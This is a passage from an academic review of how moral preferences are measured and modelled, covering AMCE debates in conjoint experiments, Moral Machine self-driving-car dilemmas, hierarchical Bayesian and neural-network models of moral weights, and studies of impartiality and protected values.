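Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) defended the AMCE in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. Three of the four had originally proposed it. They do not dispute that it can differ from the majority's preference, but say it is supposed to combine the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, as a Borda count does. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. A candidate ranked first by a minority and second by everyone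 else can therefore beat one ranked first by a majority and last by everyone else.

Bansak and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible candidates, each with a different combination of the features A, B and C. One voter ranks them like this, from best to worst: ABC, AB, AC, A, BC, B, C, none. Candidates with feature A have an average rank of 2.5, and those without it 6.5. The average ranks are 3.5 and 5.5 for B, and 4 and 5 for C. The gaps are therefore 4, 2 and 1. If opponents are drawn evenly from all eight candidates, dividing the gaps by eight gives the voter's personal effects, which are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Bansak and colleagues describe these as an intense, a moderate and a mild preference.

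But this voter gives strict priority to A over B and to B over C. The effects of A, B and C on her choices are in the ratio 4:2:1, and a weighted model can imitate such a ranking by using those same weights. "Intensity" here measures how often a feature decides her choice, not whether she would give it up for enough of something else.

The defence is persuasive for elections. Most voters are right-handed and may, other things being equal, slightly prefer a right-handed candidate. Even though an enormous majority would share this preference, it would hardly ever change a vote, so the AMCE would rightly be close to zero. Bansak and colleagues prove that, whatever voters' preferences are, the AMCE equals the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share, provided that the mix of candidates and voters in the survey matches the election.

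The closest equivalent of a vote share in the Moral Machine is the share of dilemmas in which a group survives. Someone who wants to predict the answers to more dilemmas of the same kind can use the AMCE with a clear conscience. But a person who asks whether most people think that age should count at all has asked about individuals, and for questions of that sort Bansak and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might do better to ask people directly. (Other critics complain that visitors could not tell the car to treat both groups equally, and Paulo and colleagues discuss this objection along with the reply, which relies on sliders that let visitors correct their results.)

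Researchers who run conjoint experiments have started to include these warnings in their reports. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presents AMCEs alongside marginal means, the probabilities that respondents choose a profile with a given feature, and states that neither is a majority preference. Its second warning, which matters more for moral weights, is that the differences between attributes' effects are not rates at which people would trade one attribute for another.

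The Moral Machine's AMCEs for number and age are nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49, but they don't show how visitors weigh one against the other, because the number dilemmas and the age dilemmas each held the other attribute more or less constant. In a weighted model, by contrast, nearly equal weights would imply that a visitor is roughly indifferent between saving one extra person and saving younger people instead of older ones. Awad and colleagues say that the nine effects can be meaningfully compared with each other, which is true if they are read as measures of how often each attribute prevails in its own set of dilemmas.

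### Which dilemmas are in the mix

Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes two things a researcher may want to learn from a conjoint experiment: what respondents prefer, and what makes a profile more likely to win in a particular field of competitors. He argues that the AMCE measures only the second, because it mixes preferences with the effects of which profiles compete against each other.

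His proof concerns contests where both groups have the same level of an attribute. When two young groups face each other, age cannot decide the contest, so a young group wins half of these contests on average. If young and old groups are equally common, half of a young group's contests are against another young group. A respondent who always spares the young when she can will then spare young groups 75% of the time and old groups 25% of the time, so her age effect is only 0.5. In general, the AMCE of an attribute with *k* equally common levels cannot exceed 1 − 1/*k*. Someone equally uncompromising about two attributes could thus show an effect of 0.5 for one with two levels and 0.8 for one with five. Ganter proposes a different measure, the average component preference, based on contests where the two profiles differ on the attribute.

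The Moral Machine mostly avoids this problem, because young groups always faced older ones, men always faced women and so on. The team later added a small proportion of dilemmas between groups of the same type, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues calculate that giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. The age effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.245, even if everyone's preferences stayed the same. The effect of number would not change, so an analyst would conclude that visitors cared about twice as much about number as about age.

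The survey's own results contain an even larger gap. In the entirely random dilemmas, replacing a lone adult with a lone cat lowered the chance of being spared by only 0.16, whereas the AMCE for humans over pets is 0.58. Most of the difference is probably due to who is on the other side. In a species dilemma, pets face an equal number of humans, but in a random dilemma, a lone character can face up to five others of any kind. Many visitors will sacrifice a lone adult for the larger group anyway, so replacing the adult with a cat changes fewer decisions.

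The Moral Machine's age effect also depends on who counts as young. A dilemma might set children against adults, adults against the elderly, or a mixture. Visitors may well have felt more strongly about children than about the difference between forty and seventy, but a single average combines these comparisons. The reported figure for status comes from dilemmas that set homeless people against executives, although Awad and colleagues say that including doctors, pregnant women and criminals gave a similar result.

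One remedy is to choose a mix of profiles that is relevant to the real world. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2021) examines how the distribution of profiles affects the AMCE, and has encouraged researchers to move away from making every combination equally likely. Researchers who study elections can copy the mix of real candidates, but the right mix of moral dilemmas is harder to determine. Awad and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often self-driving cars will face such choices. Runaway trolley dilemmas also have no natural frequency for researchers to copy.

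Bansak and colleagues also disagree with Ganter about what researchers want to know. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on voting, most of which did not use conjoint experiments, and found that 87% studied vote shares or individual votes. Ganter reviewed 61 articles that did use forced-choice conjoint experiments. He found that none asked only what makes profiles win, yet almost all reported AMCEs or closely related figures. If his classification is right, political scientists have mostly used AMCEs, which are a good measure of what makes profiles win, to study something else. People who cite the Moral Machine as evidence of what people value are doing the same.

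### Interactions, subgroups and individuals

Researchers can recover some of what the overall average hides by splitting the data to look for interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on another. In the invented table above, the age effect is 0.60 when there are no signals and 0.30 when the two groups have different signals. Strict priority could produce this pattern if half of the respondents always spared the group with the green light and considered age only when there were no signals, while the other half ignored signals. If everyone who considers age spares the young 80% of the time, these assumptions reproduce every number in the table. But a very large weight on legality in half of the population would also reproduce them, so the interaction shows that something overrides age for many people but does not show whether it is a rule.

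Awad and colleagues estimated interactions of this sort, splitting the results by whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and the signals. The size of an interaction can depend on which level of an attribute serves as the baseline, and failing to find an interaction does not show that there is none. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* discusses both problems. To address the second, it fixed in advance the largest change in an effect that would count as negligible and tested whether the true change was smaller.

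The Moral Machine team also compared subgroups of respondents by gender, age, politics, income, education and religion. All nine effects pointed the same way in every subgroup. For instance, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly. In a model that included all six characteristics at once, the differences were small, below 0.1 for every attribute. This makes the unrepresentative sample less of a concern, at least for these characteristics. It is not evidence that visitors agreed with each other, because every subgroup could contain the same mix of people who weigh considerations and people who follow rules.

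*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) presents a technique for dividing the AMCE, treated as a total effect, into a direct part and an indirect part that works through what respondents infer. For example, respondents who see a Black candidate may assume the candidate belongs to a certain party and react to that. Similarly, visitors to the Moral Machine may have spared children because children have more years of life ahead of them, or because they seemed more innocent. If so, a "weight on youth" would misdescribe what mattered to them, and their choices might change if the child were terminally ill. Randomising the attributes does not separate the two parts. Researchers need further information, such as what respondents assume about a profile, which the Moral Machine did not collect.

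None of these splits identifies an individual's view. Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten, in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2025), argue that many of the questions in the dispute can be answered only with individual-level data, and they estimate a separate effect for each respondent. Bansak and colleagues are pessimistic about using typical conjoint data to estimate how many people prefer a feature, because each person makes only a handful of relevant choices. The Moral Machine is an extreme case because each session has only two age dilemmas. A visitor who ignores age has a 25% chance of sparing the younger group both times, so sparing it twice hardly proves that a visitor has a rule.

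Across many visitors, though, even two answers each contain information that is lost in the AMCE. Consider again the two populations with an age effect of 0.49. If every visitor spares the younger group with probability 0.745, independently each time, 0.745² or 55.5% of visitors will spare it in both dilemmas and 6.5% in neither. If 49% always spare it and 51% ignore age, the figures are 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.25 = 61.75% and 12.75%. A difference of that size would be easy to detect in millions of sessions, and it would show that visitors differ from one another and roughly by how much. But researchers still couldn't tell which of the visitors who spared the younger group twice would do so a hundred times, or what it would take to make them stop.

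## Fitting moral weights to individual respondents

One visitor's answers to two Moral Machine dilemmas about age reveal very little about her. But many other visitors answered similar questions, and their answers help predict what she is likely to value. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* to estimate a separate set of weights for each respondent.

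They call the fitted weights "moral principles", which could mislead readers. Each principle is a number, such as 0.9 for youth, not a rule such as "never steer a car into a bystander", and their model doesn't forbid any action.

### One dilemma, worked through

For each option, the model starts from a list of who would survive. The list has 24 entries, which cover the site's twenty characters and circumstances such as crossing on a red light. The model then uses a grid of zeros and ones to convert the list into 18 more abstract features. A girl counts as human, female and young. Other features include being old, pregnant, a doctor, homeless, a criminal or a passenger, and one records whether the car has to swerve. Because boys and girls share some features, a choice about a boy also gives information about how the respondent would treat a girl.

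Each respondent has one weight per feature, and the logistic rule turns the difference between the two weighted sums into a probability of swerving.

Suppose two old men are crossing legally in front of the car, and a girl is crossing illegally in the other lane. Swerving saves the men and staying on course saves the girl. With invented weights, and a weight of zero for being male, the sums are:

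| Feature | Weight | Swerve (saves two old men) | Stay (saves one girl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Female | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Young | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Old | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Crossing legally | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Crossing illegally | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Swerving | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The difference is 0.2, so this respondent swerves with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%.

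A second respondent might have the same weights, except that swerving counts −3. Her predicted chance of swerving is only 8%, but it would rise to 65% if five old men were in the car's path instead of two. If she believes that nobody may steer a car into a bystander, the model is wrong about her even within the range of numbers the survey used.

### Borrowing from the group

Eight or thirteen answers are too few to pin down 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights are a random draw from a distribution that describes her group:

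*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the list of person *i*'s weights, *w*ᵍ is the list of the group's average weights, and Σᵍ is a covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries show how much group members differ in the weight they give each feature, and its other entries show which weights tend to go together. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the individuals and the group at the same time. Each person's answers improve the estimate of the group, and the group's distribution helps estimate the weights that a person's own answers leave uncertain.

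The model uses the covariance matrix to fill many of the gaps left by a respondent's answers. Suppose the weights on infants and on pregnant women each have a standard deviation of 0.5 in some group, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If a respondent's answers put her weight on infants 1.0 above the average, the model's estimate of her weight on pregnant women will be 0.8 above the average, even if she has never faced a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it. As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 99 Danish respondents and obtained average weights for the group, a covariance matrix and a profile of each person.

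The group's bell curve acts as a prior, so it pulls an absolutist's estimated weights towards those of people who make trade-offs. The second respondent's weight on swerving would have to be about −8.2 for her to have less than a 1% chance of swerving to save five old men. That is nearly eight standard deviations below the average in a group where this weight has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.

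In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) asks more generally whether people's weights cluster around a group norm, with very few people far from it. Sivill suspects that Kim and colleagues chose normal distributions mainly for practical reasons. Sivill also added deontological statements to the model as prior assumptions about the weights, and reports that this improved its predictions. This is a sensible way to use what people say about their principles, but a rule that enters the model as a prior on one weight can still be outweighed by others.

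Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested the bell-curve assumption on simulated respondents. They generated populations whose weights had the same averages and covariances but increasingly lopsided distributions. They gave the Bayesian model the correct averages and covariances and let it assume a normal distribution. When that assumption was wrong, a neural network trained on up to 2,000 simulated respondents predicted choices better. Wiedeman and colleagues did not tailor the network to individuals, because adjusting it with eight of each person's own answers had brought no significant benefit. All the simulated people chose by adding up weights, so the study did not cover people who follow rules.

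### How a learner infers other people's weights

Kim and colleagues took the structure of their model from a theory of how children learn morality. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how a child who sees a few adults make a few decisions forms moral views about people and situations she has never encountered. They propose that she infers how much weight the adults put on different kinds of relationship.

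In the theory, a person's utility includes other people's welfare:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

R is a person's own welfare, γᵢ is the share of *i*'s concern that goes to others, and αᵢⱼ is how much *i* values person *j*. αᵢⱼ is the sum of *i*'s weights on every relationship between the two, plus any special attachment. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use six "principles": concern for oneself, kin, one's in-group, all people, those with whom one has a history of mutual help, and members of a wider cooperative community.

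Suppose a girl watches her uncle choose between giving 10 units of welfare to his sister and 15 to a stranger. She considers two hypotheses about how he weighs people. A parochial uncle puts a weight of 0.4 on kin and 0.2 on all people. His sister belongs to both groups, so she counts for 0.6 and the stranger for 0.2. An impartial uncle puts 0.1 on kin and 0.5 on all people, so his sister again counts for 0.6 but the stranger for 0.5. Leaving out γ, which only changes the scale, the parochial uncle compares 6 with 3 and the impartial one compares 6 with 7.5. Under the logistic rule, the parochial uncle chooses his sister with a probability of 95%, and the impartial one with a probability of 18%.

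If the girl initially thinks both hypotheses are equally likely and the uncle gives to his sister, the probability that he is parochial rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.18), or about 84%. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 96%. She can then predict how he would treat a cousin she has never heard of, because she has learned about the weight he gives to kin in general, not just to his sister. If she also assumes that members of a community have similar weights, she has learned something about his neighbours as well.

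Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with twenty agents in two groups. A learner mostly saw decisions by its own relatives and group, so it quickly inferred their weights but remained unsure about the other group's. Learners then set their own weights, partly by moving them towards the weights of those they valued. They also adjusted their weights to fit their attachments, as a man who falls in love with an outsider might come to care more about outsiders in general.

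The theory concerns how people divide their concern among others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules of the form "do not X" for later work, along with the possibility that some values cannot be compared on a common scale. They suggest that a learner could interpret "Family comes first!" as meaning that the weight on kin is higher than the other weights. But with any finite weights, a large enough benefit to strangers would outweigh a benefit to kin, so the learner would misunderstand a speaker who meant that family always comes first.

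### What the prediction tests compare

To test their model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed a session and used the first thirteen decisions from each, 130,000 in all. They fitted the model to samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, treating each sample as one group. They used eight of each person's answers to estimate the weights and tested the model's predictions on the other five.

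They compared it with three simpler models. The first gives everybody the same weights, one for each character. The second also gives everybody the same weights, but on the 18 abstract features. The third gives each respondent her own weights on the features, but estimates them without using the other respondents' answers.

The full model predicted better than all three, and its accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew. The two models with shared weights also improved with sample size, but the third model's accuracy stayed flat because it doesn't use one person's answers to predict another's. Kim and colleagues graph the accuracies without giving percentages, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Sivill, who rebuilt the model for 201 people driving a virtual-reality car towards male figures of different ages, reports an accuracy of 82%. But those dilemmas had only six features,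 so the figure doesn't apply to the Moral Machine.

The comparison shows that people differ from one another in stable ways, since individual weights outperformed shared ones, and that other people's answers help to predict a person's choices. It doesn't show that people choose by weighing considerations, because all four models use weights and none is a rule such as "always stay on course" or "save humans first, then the larger number".

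Kim and colleagues could have looked for that first rule fairly easily by counting the respondents who kept the car on course all thirteen times, but they report no such count. Because chance decides which group is in the way, a respondent who doesn't care whether the car swerves has a 1 in 8,192 chance of doing this, so we would expect about one among 10,000 such people. A count in the hundreds would suggest that quite a few people follow the rule or put an enormous weight on inaction.

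### Fast answers and hard choices

Kim and colleagues also analysed response times, using 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States and leaving out answers that took more than two minutes. For each judgment they calculated the fitted probability *p* of swerving and defined certainty as |*p* − 0.5|. In the worked example, certainty is 0.05 for the first respondent and 0.42 for the second, who strongly dislikes swerving. Respondents answered faster when certainty was higher. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that their model describes how people resolve dilemmas, with closely balanced trade-offs taking longer to settle.

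People who follow a rule could produce the same pattern. Someone who always stays on course only has to see where the car is heading, so she answers quickly. Because she never swerves, the model assigns her a large negative weight on swerving, and her certainty is high. If other respondents are slower and do weigh the options, fast answers will go with high certainty across the sample, even if no individual slows down for hard cases.

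Looking at one person at a time is only of limited help in telling rules from weights. Someone who saves humans before animals, and compares numbers only when species doesn't settle the choice, should choose quickly between a man and a dog and more slowly between two groups of people. The fitted model's prediction will probably also be more certain for the first choice, so the difference in speed may not show whether the person is following a rule or weighing.

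A better test would keep a man on one side and add dogs to the other. Each extra dog brings a weigher closer to her balance point and should slow her down, at least until the dogs outweigh the man. Someone who gives humans strict priority should slow down only by the time it takes to look at a more crowded picture. Adding people to the man's side instead would provide a baseline, because it would crowd the picture just as much while making the choice easier for the weigher.

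Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues modelled choices and response times together in a follow-up, *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*. In a drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence for the two options accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines both the choice and the response time. They let the weighted features set the speed and direction of the accumulation, fitted the model to 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents, and report that it predicted both choices and times. This is a more demanding test than a correlation, but it doesn't distinguish a very strong drift in one direction from a rule that decides the case immediately.

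### What a neural network found missing

Any weighted model depends on its list of features, and the researcher may have left some out. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a neural network to look for such omissions. Their data were 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they pooled all respondents.

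Agrawal and colleagues started with a "hybrid" model that adds up a value for each character saved and subtracts penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The network received the same information about each dilemma but could combine it in any way. Wherever its predictions differed sharply from the hybrid model's, the researchers looked for a missing consideration, added it to the model as a new term, and repeated the process.

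They used the network's predictions as a guide because in such a large collection the biggest gaps between a model and the data are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice. The network, which had learned from the whole collection, predicted 17%.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
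|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values for characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of the two | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with all the added terms | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The first big omission concerned animals. When the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane, the hybrid model added up the two penalties and often predicted that people would let the person die. In one such dilemma it predicted that 70% would do so, but only 30% of 2,541 respondents did. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people save humans over animals regardless of the signals and the car's position. They called this a deontological principle, "a moral rule independent of the consequences of the action", and added it to the model. They then added similar terms for young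 against old and for the other contrasts built into the survey.

In the equations, though, the new rule is another weight. It adds a fixed amount to the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals, however many there are of each. In the final model this amount is 1.034, while a man is worth 0.339 and a dog 0.333, so almost all of the preference for humans now comes from the rule-like term rather than the characters' values. But on these three numbers alone, without the terms for signals and the car's position, five dogs outweigh one man by 1.665 to 1.373, so whether the rule prevails still depends on the consequences.

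With the new term, the model mispredicted choices about criminals, so Agrawal and colleagues added an exception to the rule, another term that took most of the bonus away from criminals. They confirmed the effect in a preregistered experiment with new participants. When the car was heading for a person crossing legally and saving them meant killing a dog, 88% of participants saved a homeless man but only 65% saved a criminal.

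A second finding is harder to explain with a weighted sum. Adding one woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman should not change people's answers, because the two extra women cancel out in any sum. In the Moral Machine data, the answers were nearly the same when the girl's side was crossing legally. But when it was crossing illegally and the car was heading for it, 66% saved the girl on her own and only 53% saved the girl with the woman. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people who knowingly break the law give up some of their protection, and that a child on her own does not know what she is doing. If so, respondents were judging responsibility, which a fixed penalty for each person who crosses illegally does not capture. The follow-up experiment found significant differences in three of the four cases where Agrawal and colleagues expected them. As printed, however,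 its percentages show the opposite pattern, with 64% to 75% saving the child alone and 70% to 81% saving the child with an adult, so either the column labels are swapped or the effect reversed.

The effect of the signals also depended on the victim. When there was no signal, participants saved a man in the car's path 14% of the time, well below 25%, the midpoint between their rates for legal and illegal crossing. For a woman, the rate without a signal was close to the midpoint. People seem to have given women, but not men, the benefit of the doubt.

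Together, these additions raised the accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, which matches the network. The hybrid model therefore comes close to the best pooled prediction with only 22 weights, but closing the remaining gap took 21 added contrasts with nine terms each. (Starting from every two-way and three-way combination of features and pruning the useless ones reached only 75.8%.) As the last row of the table shows, someone who knew the most common answer to every dilemma would still be wrong about one choice in five, because respondents disagree with each other or with themselves. Neither the network nor the weighted model has information about who is answering. If some respondents follow a rule that most people reject, those choices count as errors for both models.

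### Putting the weights into words

The simplest way to check whether a fitted weight misrepresents someone is to show it to them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did something close to this with 450 people. Their dilemmas came from everyday life, and the question was which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable", so the results are only indirect evidence about dilemmas that involve killing.

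A language model wrote reasons for and against the actions and condensed them into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and privacy. The researchers then located each dimension in the numerical representation that a second language model gives to a text, so that every action had a score on all ten. Each participant made twenty choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weight that participant gave each dimension. One group only made choices. After each choice, a second group saw three statements about what the choice implied they valued, and could keep or remove each one. A third group could change the strength of each statement on a five-step scale. The researchers then adjusted the estimated weights towards this feedback.

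For people who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted a left-out choice correctly 8.1 percentage points more often than ten random ones. Feedback added 4.5 points for those who kept or removed statements and 2.3 points for those who adjusted them. It helped most when the model was fitted to few choices. So people can correct a model of their moral preferences, and their corrections contain information that their choices did not.

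Participants' approval is weaker evidence. They preferred the summaries of their values that took account of their feedback. But in a parallel experiment on films, people who had kept or removed statements also clearly preferred the corrected summaries, even though the corrections had not improved the predictions. If people recognise themselves in a list of weights, that doesn't show that the list is accurate, let alone that they choose by weighing.

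The format also limits what participants can object to. They can dispute how much privacy matters to them, but not whether it should be weighed at all. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to betray a confidence can move privacy to the top of the scale, but the program converts that rating into a number, which a large enough gain in efficiency or social harmony can outweigh.

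## Asking people directly whether they refuse a trade-off

If a survey only asks how much something matters, people can't answer that it should not count at all. To allow that answer, some psychologists have added a third option to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and others have asked people outright whether certain acts are unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Many people say they refuse the trade-off, but they often accept a version of it when the question is put differently.

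### A third option for self-driving cars

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group should die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice explained why people seemed to want cars to favour women, the young and the rich. They put eight general questions about programming cars to 2,352 people, in samples roughly representative of the United States and Britain. One group had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other group had a third option, which in this example was to treat the lives of men and women equally.

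When people had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. Both favour women, but the Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.12 for gender means that its visitors spared women in only 56% of gender dilemmas. Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only gender, whereas in the Moral Machine the crossing signals or the need to swerve could also affect the choice. Someone who very slightly prefers to save women will choose them whenever nothing else is at stake, but much less reliably when something is. The 87.7% is therefore the share of people who prefer to save women, however weakly, and the 97.9% suggests that most of them would rather not favour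 either sex.

In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One considered only circumstances, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car, but the question bundled the features together, so people who wanted cars to protect children but not the rich could not express that view.

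Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The averages might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

### The reply: loaded wording and sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same journal, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team concede that their visitors had no way to state a preference for equality. But they point out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, because the two outcomes in every dilemma also differed in at least one other way. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine attributes, but it ranked third.

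Their main complaint is about wording. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the options were to kill children and save elderly people, to kill elderly people and save children, or to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". The third option leaves out the word "kill", which makes it sound nicer than the other two. One could describe the same policy as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. The second study used wording between these extremes, and support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. On age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. The second study also recruited its participants differently, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. A clear majority still wanted cars to ignore age, and support for ignoring gender hardly changed.

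Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data on how people explained their own decisions. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could explain their choices by setting nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and anyone who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle, which had no label. The analysis covers 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

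The sliders confirmed four strong preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. The dilemmas had shown only weak preferences about inaction, pedestrians, fitness and gender, and the most common slider setting for each of these was equality. The results of the two methods clearly differed only on social status. Visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they most often chose to treat everyone the same. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemma choices reflected an implicit bias that visitors would not want cars to act on.

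This is good evidence that the preference for the young is not merely a product of forced choice, but the sliders' starting positions may have influenced the answers. The website set each slider to a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices she had just made. Someone whose thirteen answers had favoured children therefore had to contradict them to ask for equality. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with only visitors who had moved the slider in question. This check excludes visitors who never touched the slider, but it still includes those who moved it a little and stopped near where it began.

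The two teams disagree only about age, which is less than their exchange suggests. Both found that most people want more lives saved and that equality is the most common answer on gender, fitness and status. Bigman and Gray's second study and the sliders both show that many people want the law to count.

### Impartiality needs a second rule

An instruction to treat people equally does not settle what a car should do when it must hit somebody. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that what people want is better described as impartiality than as equal treatment. They use philosopher Bernard Gert's concept, in which a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. Impartiality in this sense only rules out ways of deciding. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve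 into a man, it could ignore gender by choosing at random, alternating from one accident to the next, or always staying on course. Staying on course does not give the woman an equal chance, so it is impartial without being equal in every sense.

To find out which rule people prefer, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions, with a different impartial rule as the third option, and every participant answered all nine. The impartial options explicitly mentioned killing. One was to alternate between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person, "killing" each in turn.

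| | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|
| All nine questions | 68% |
| Gender | 90% |
| Social status | 74% |
| Age | 41% |
| Rule: stay on course | 76% |
| Rule: choose at random | 67% |
| Rule: alternate | 61% |

Most people therefore still chose impartiality on gender and status when the wording did not favor it. On age, however, 59% preferred to save the child, which is closer to the Moral Machine's result than to Bigman and Gray's. Paulo and colleagues suspect their result differs from Bigman and Gray's because they offered concrete rules, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about equality in general.

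The rule clearly influenced the answers, which makes them harder to interpret. Someone who wants cars to ignore status but finds alternation grotesque may choose to save the doctor in that version. Some of those who let the car stay on course may have cared more about not turning it towards anyone than about impartiality. The percentages are also rough because only 102 people answered.

De Freitas and Cikara (2021), in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*, measured how people react to a car's programming. As Paulo and colleagues report, participants were morally outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular social group, even when it was not a group they favoured. Cars that chose their victims at random provoked less outrage. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer random choice. Paulo and colleagues think people like random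 choice only because it is impartial. Their own result supports this view, since staying on course was more popular than choosing at random.

### Ignoring a feature and giving it a small weight

A modeller might treat the wish to ignore age as a very small weight on age. Suppose each life counts 1 and each young person an extra 0.1. If a car must hit either a young person or an old one, it always spares the young one, because nothing else separates them. If it must choose between saving eleven young people and twelve old ones, the totals are 12.1 and 12, so it lets the twelve die, whereas someone who ignored age would save them.

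A weight of exactly zero fixes both cases but doesn't explain why someone would object to using age to decide who dies. If one car always hits the older of two pedestrians and another chooses at random, one person dies either way. With no weight on age, the two policies score the same, and nobody should mind which one the manufacturer installs. But a person who thinks that age must not decide who lives will object to the first car. She thinks "he is older" may not count as a reason for hitting him, which is different from being indifferent to age as she is to the colour of the pedestrians' coats. The outrage that De Freitas and Cikara measured makes sense on this view. It is puzzling if people merely give group membership a small weight, because then they should be mildly pleased when a car spares the group they favour.

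The modeller can respond by adding a penalty for policies that take age into account, but a finite penalty represents someone who would rather not use age, not someone who thinks it is wrong for anyone to do so.

However, a vote for the third option does not prove that someone excludes the reason. She may have no opinion, or she may have chosen the answer that sounded most respectable. She may also be torn, like people who report that they cannot decide between two patients, a conflict that Flanigan and Si's model separates from indifference. And ruling out age as a reason is different from ruling out killing. Most people who wanted cars to treat men and women equally also wanted them to save the larger group, so they accepted trade-offs based on numbers.

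### Values that people say are not for sale

Psychologists who study protected values ask about the refusal itself. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the usual measure in 1997. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, reproduce it for the case of causing the extinction of fish species. Participants choose one of three statements:

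- I do not object to this.
- This is acceptable if the benefits, whether money or something else, are large enough.
- This is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits.

Anyone who picks the last statement has a protected value for fish species. Taken literally, that statement expresses an absolute constraint, because the second statement already covers everyone who has a threshold.

Protected values are common, at least among American students. In a sample of 48 from *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008), the share who held one ranged from 19% for a problem about jobs to 56% for one about dolphins. Bartels's doctoral dissertation, *Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (2007), reports Baron and Spranca's finding that people with protected values are more likely to think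 it equally wrong to cause one extinction as to cause five. Psychologists call this quantity insensitivity. Someone who weighs outcomes should think five extinctions worse, but the number may not matter to someone who asks only whether an act breaks a rule.

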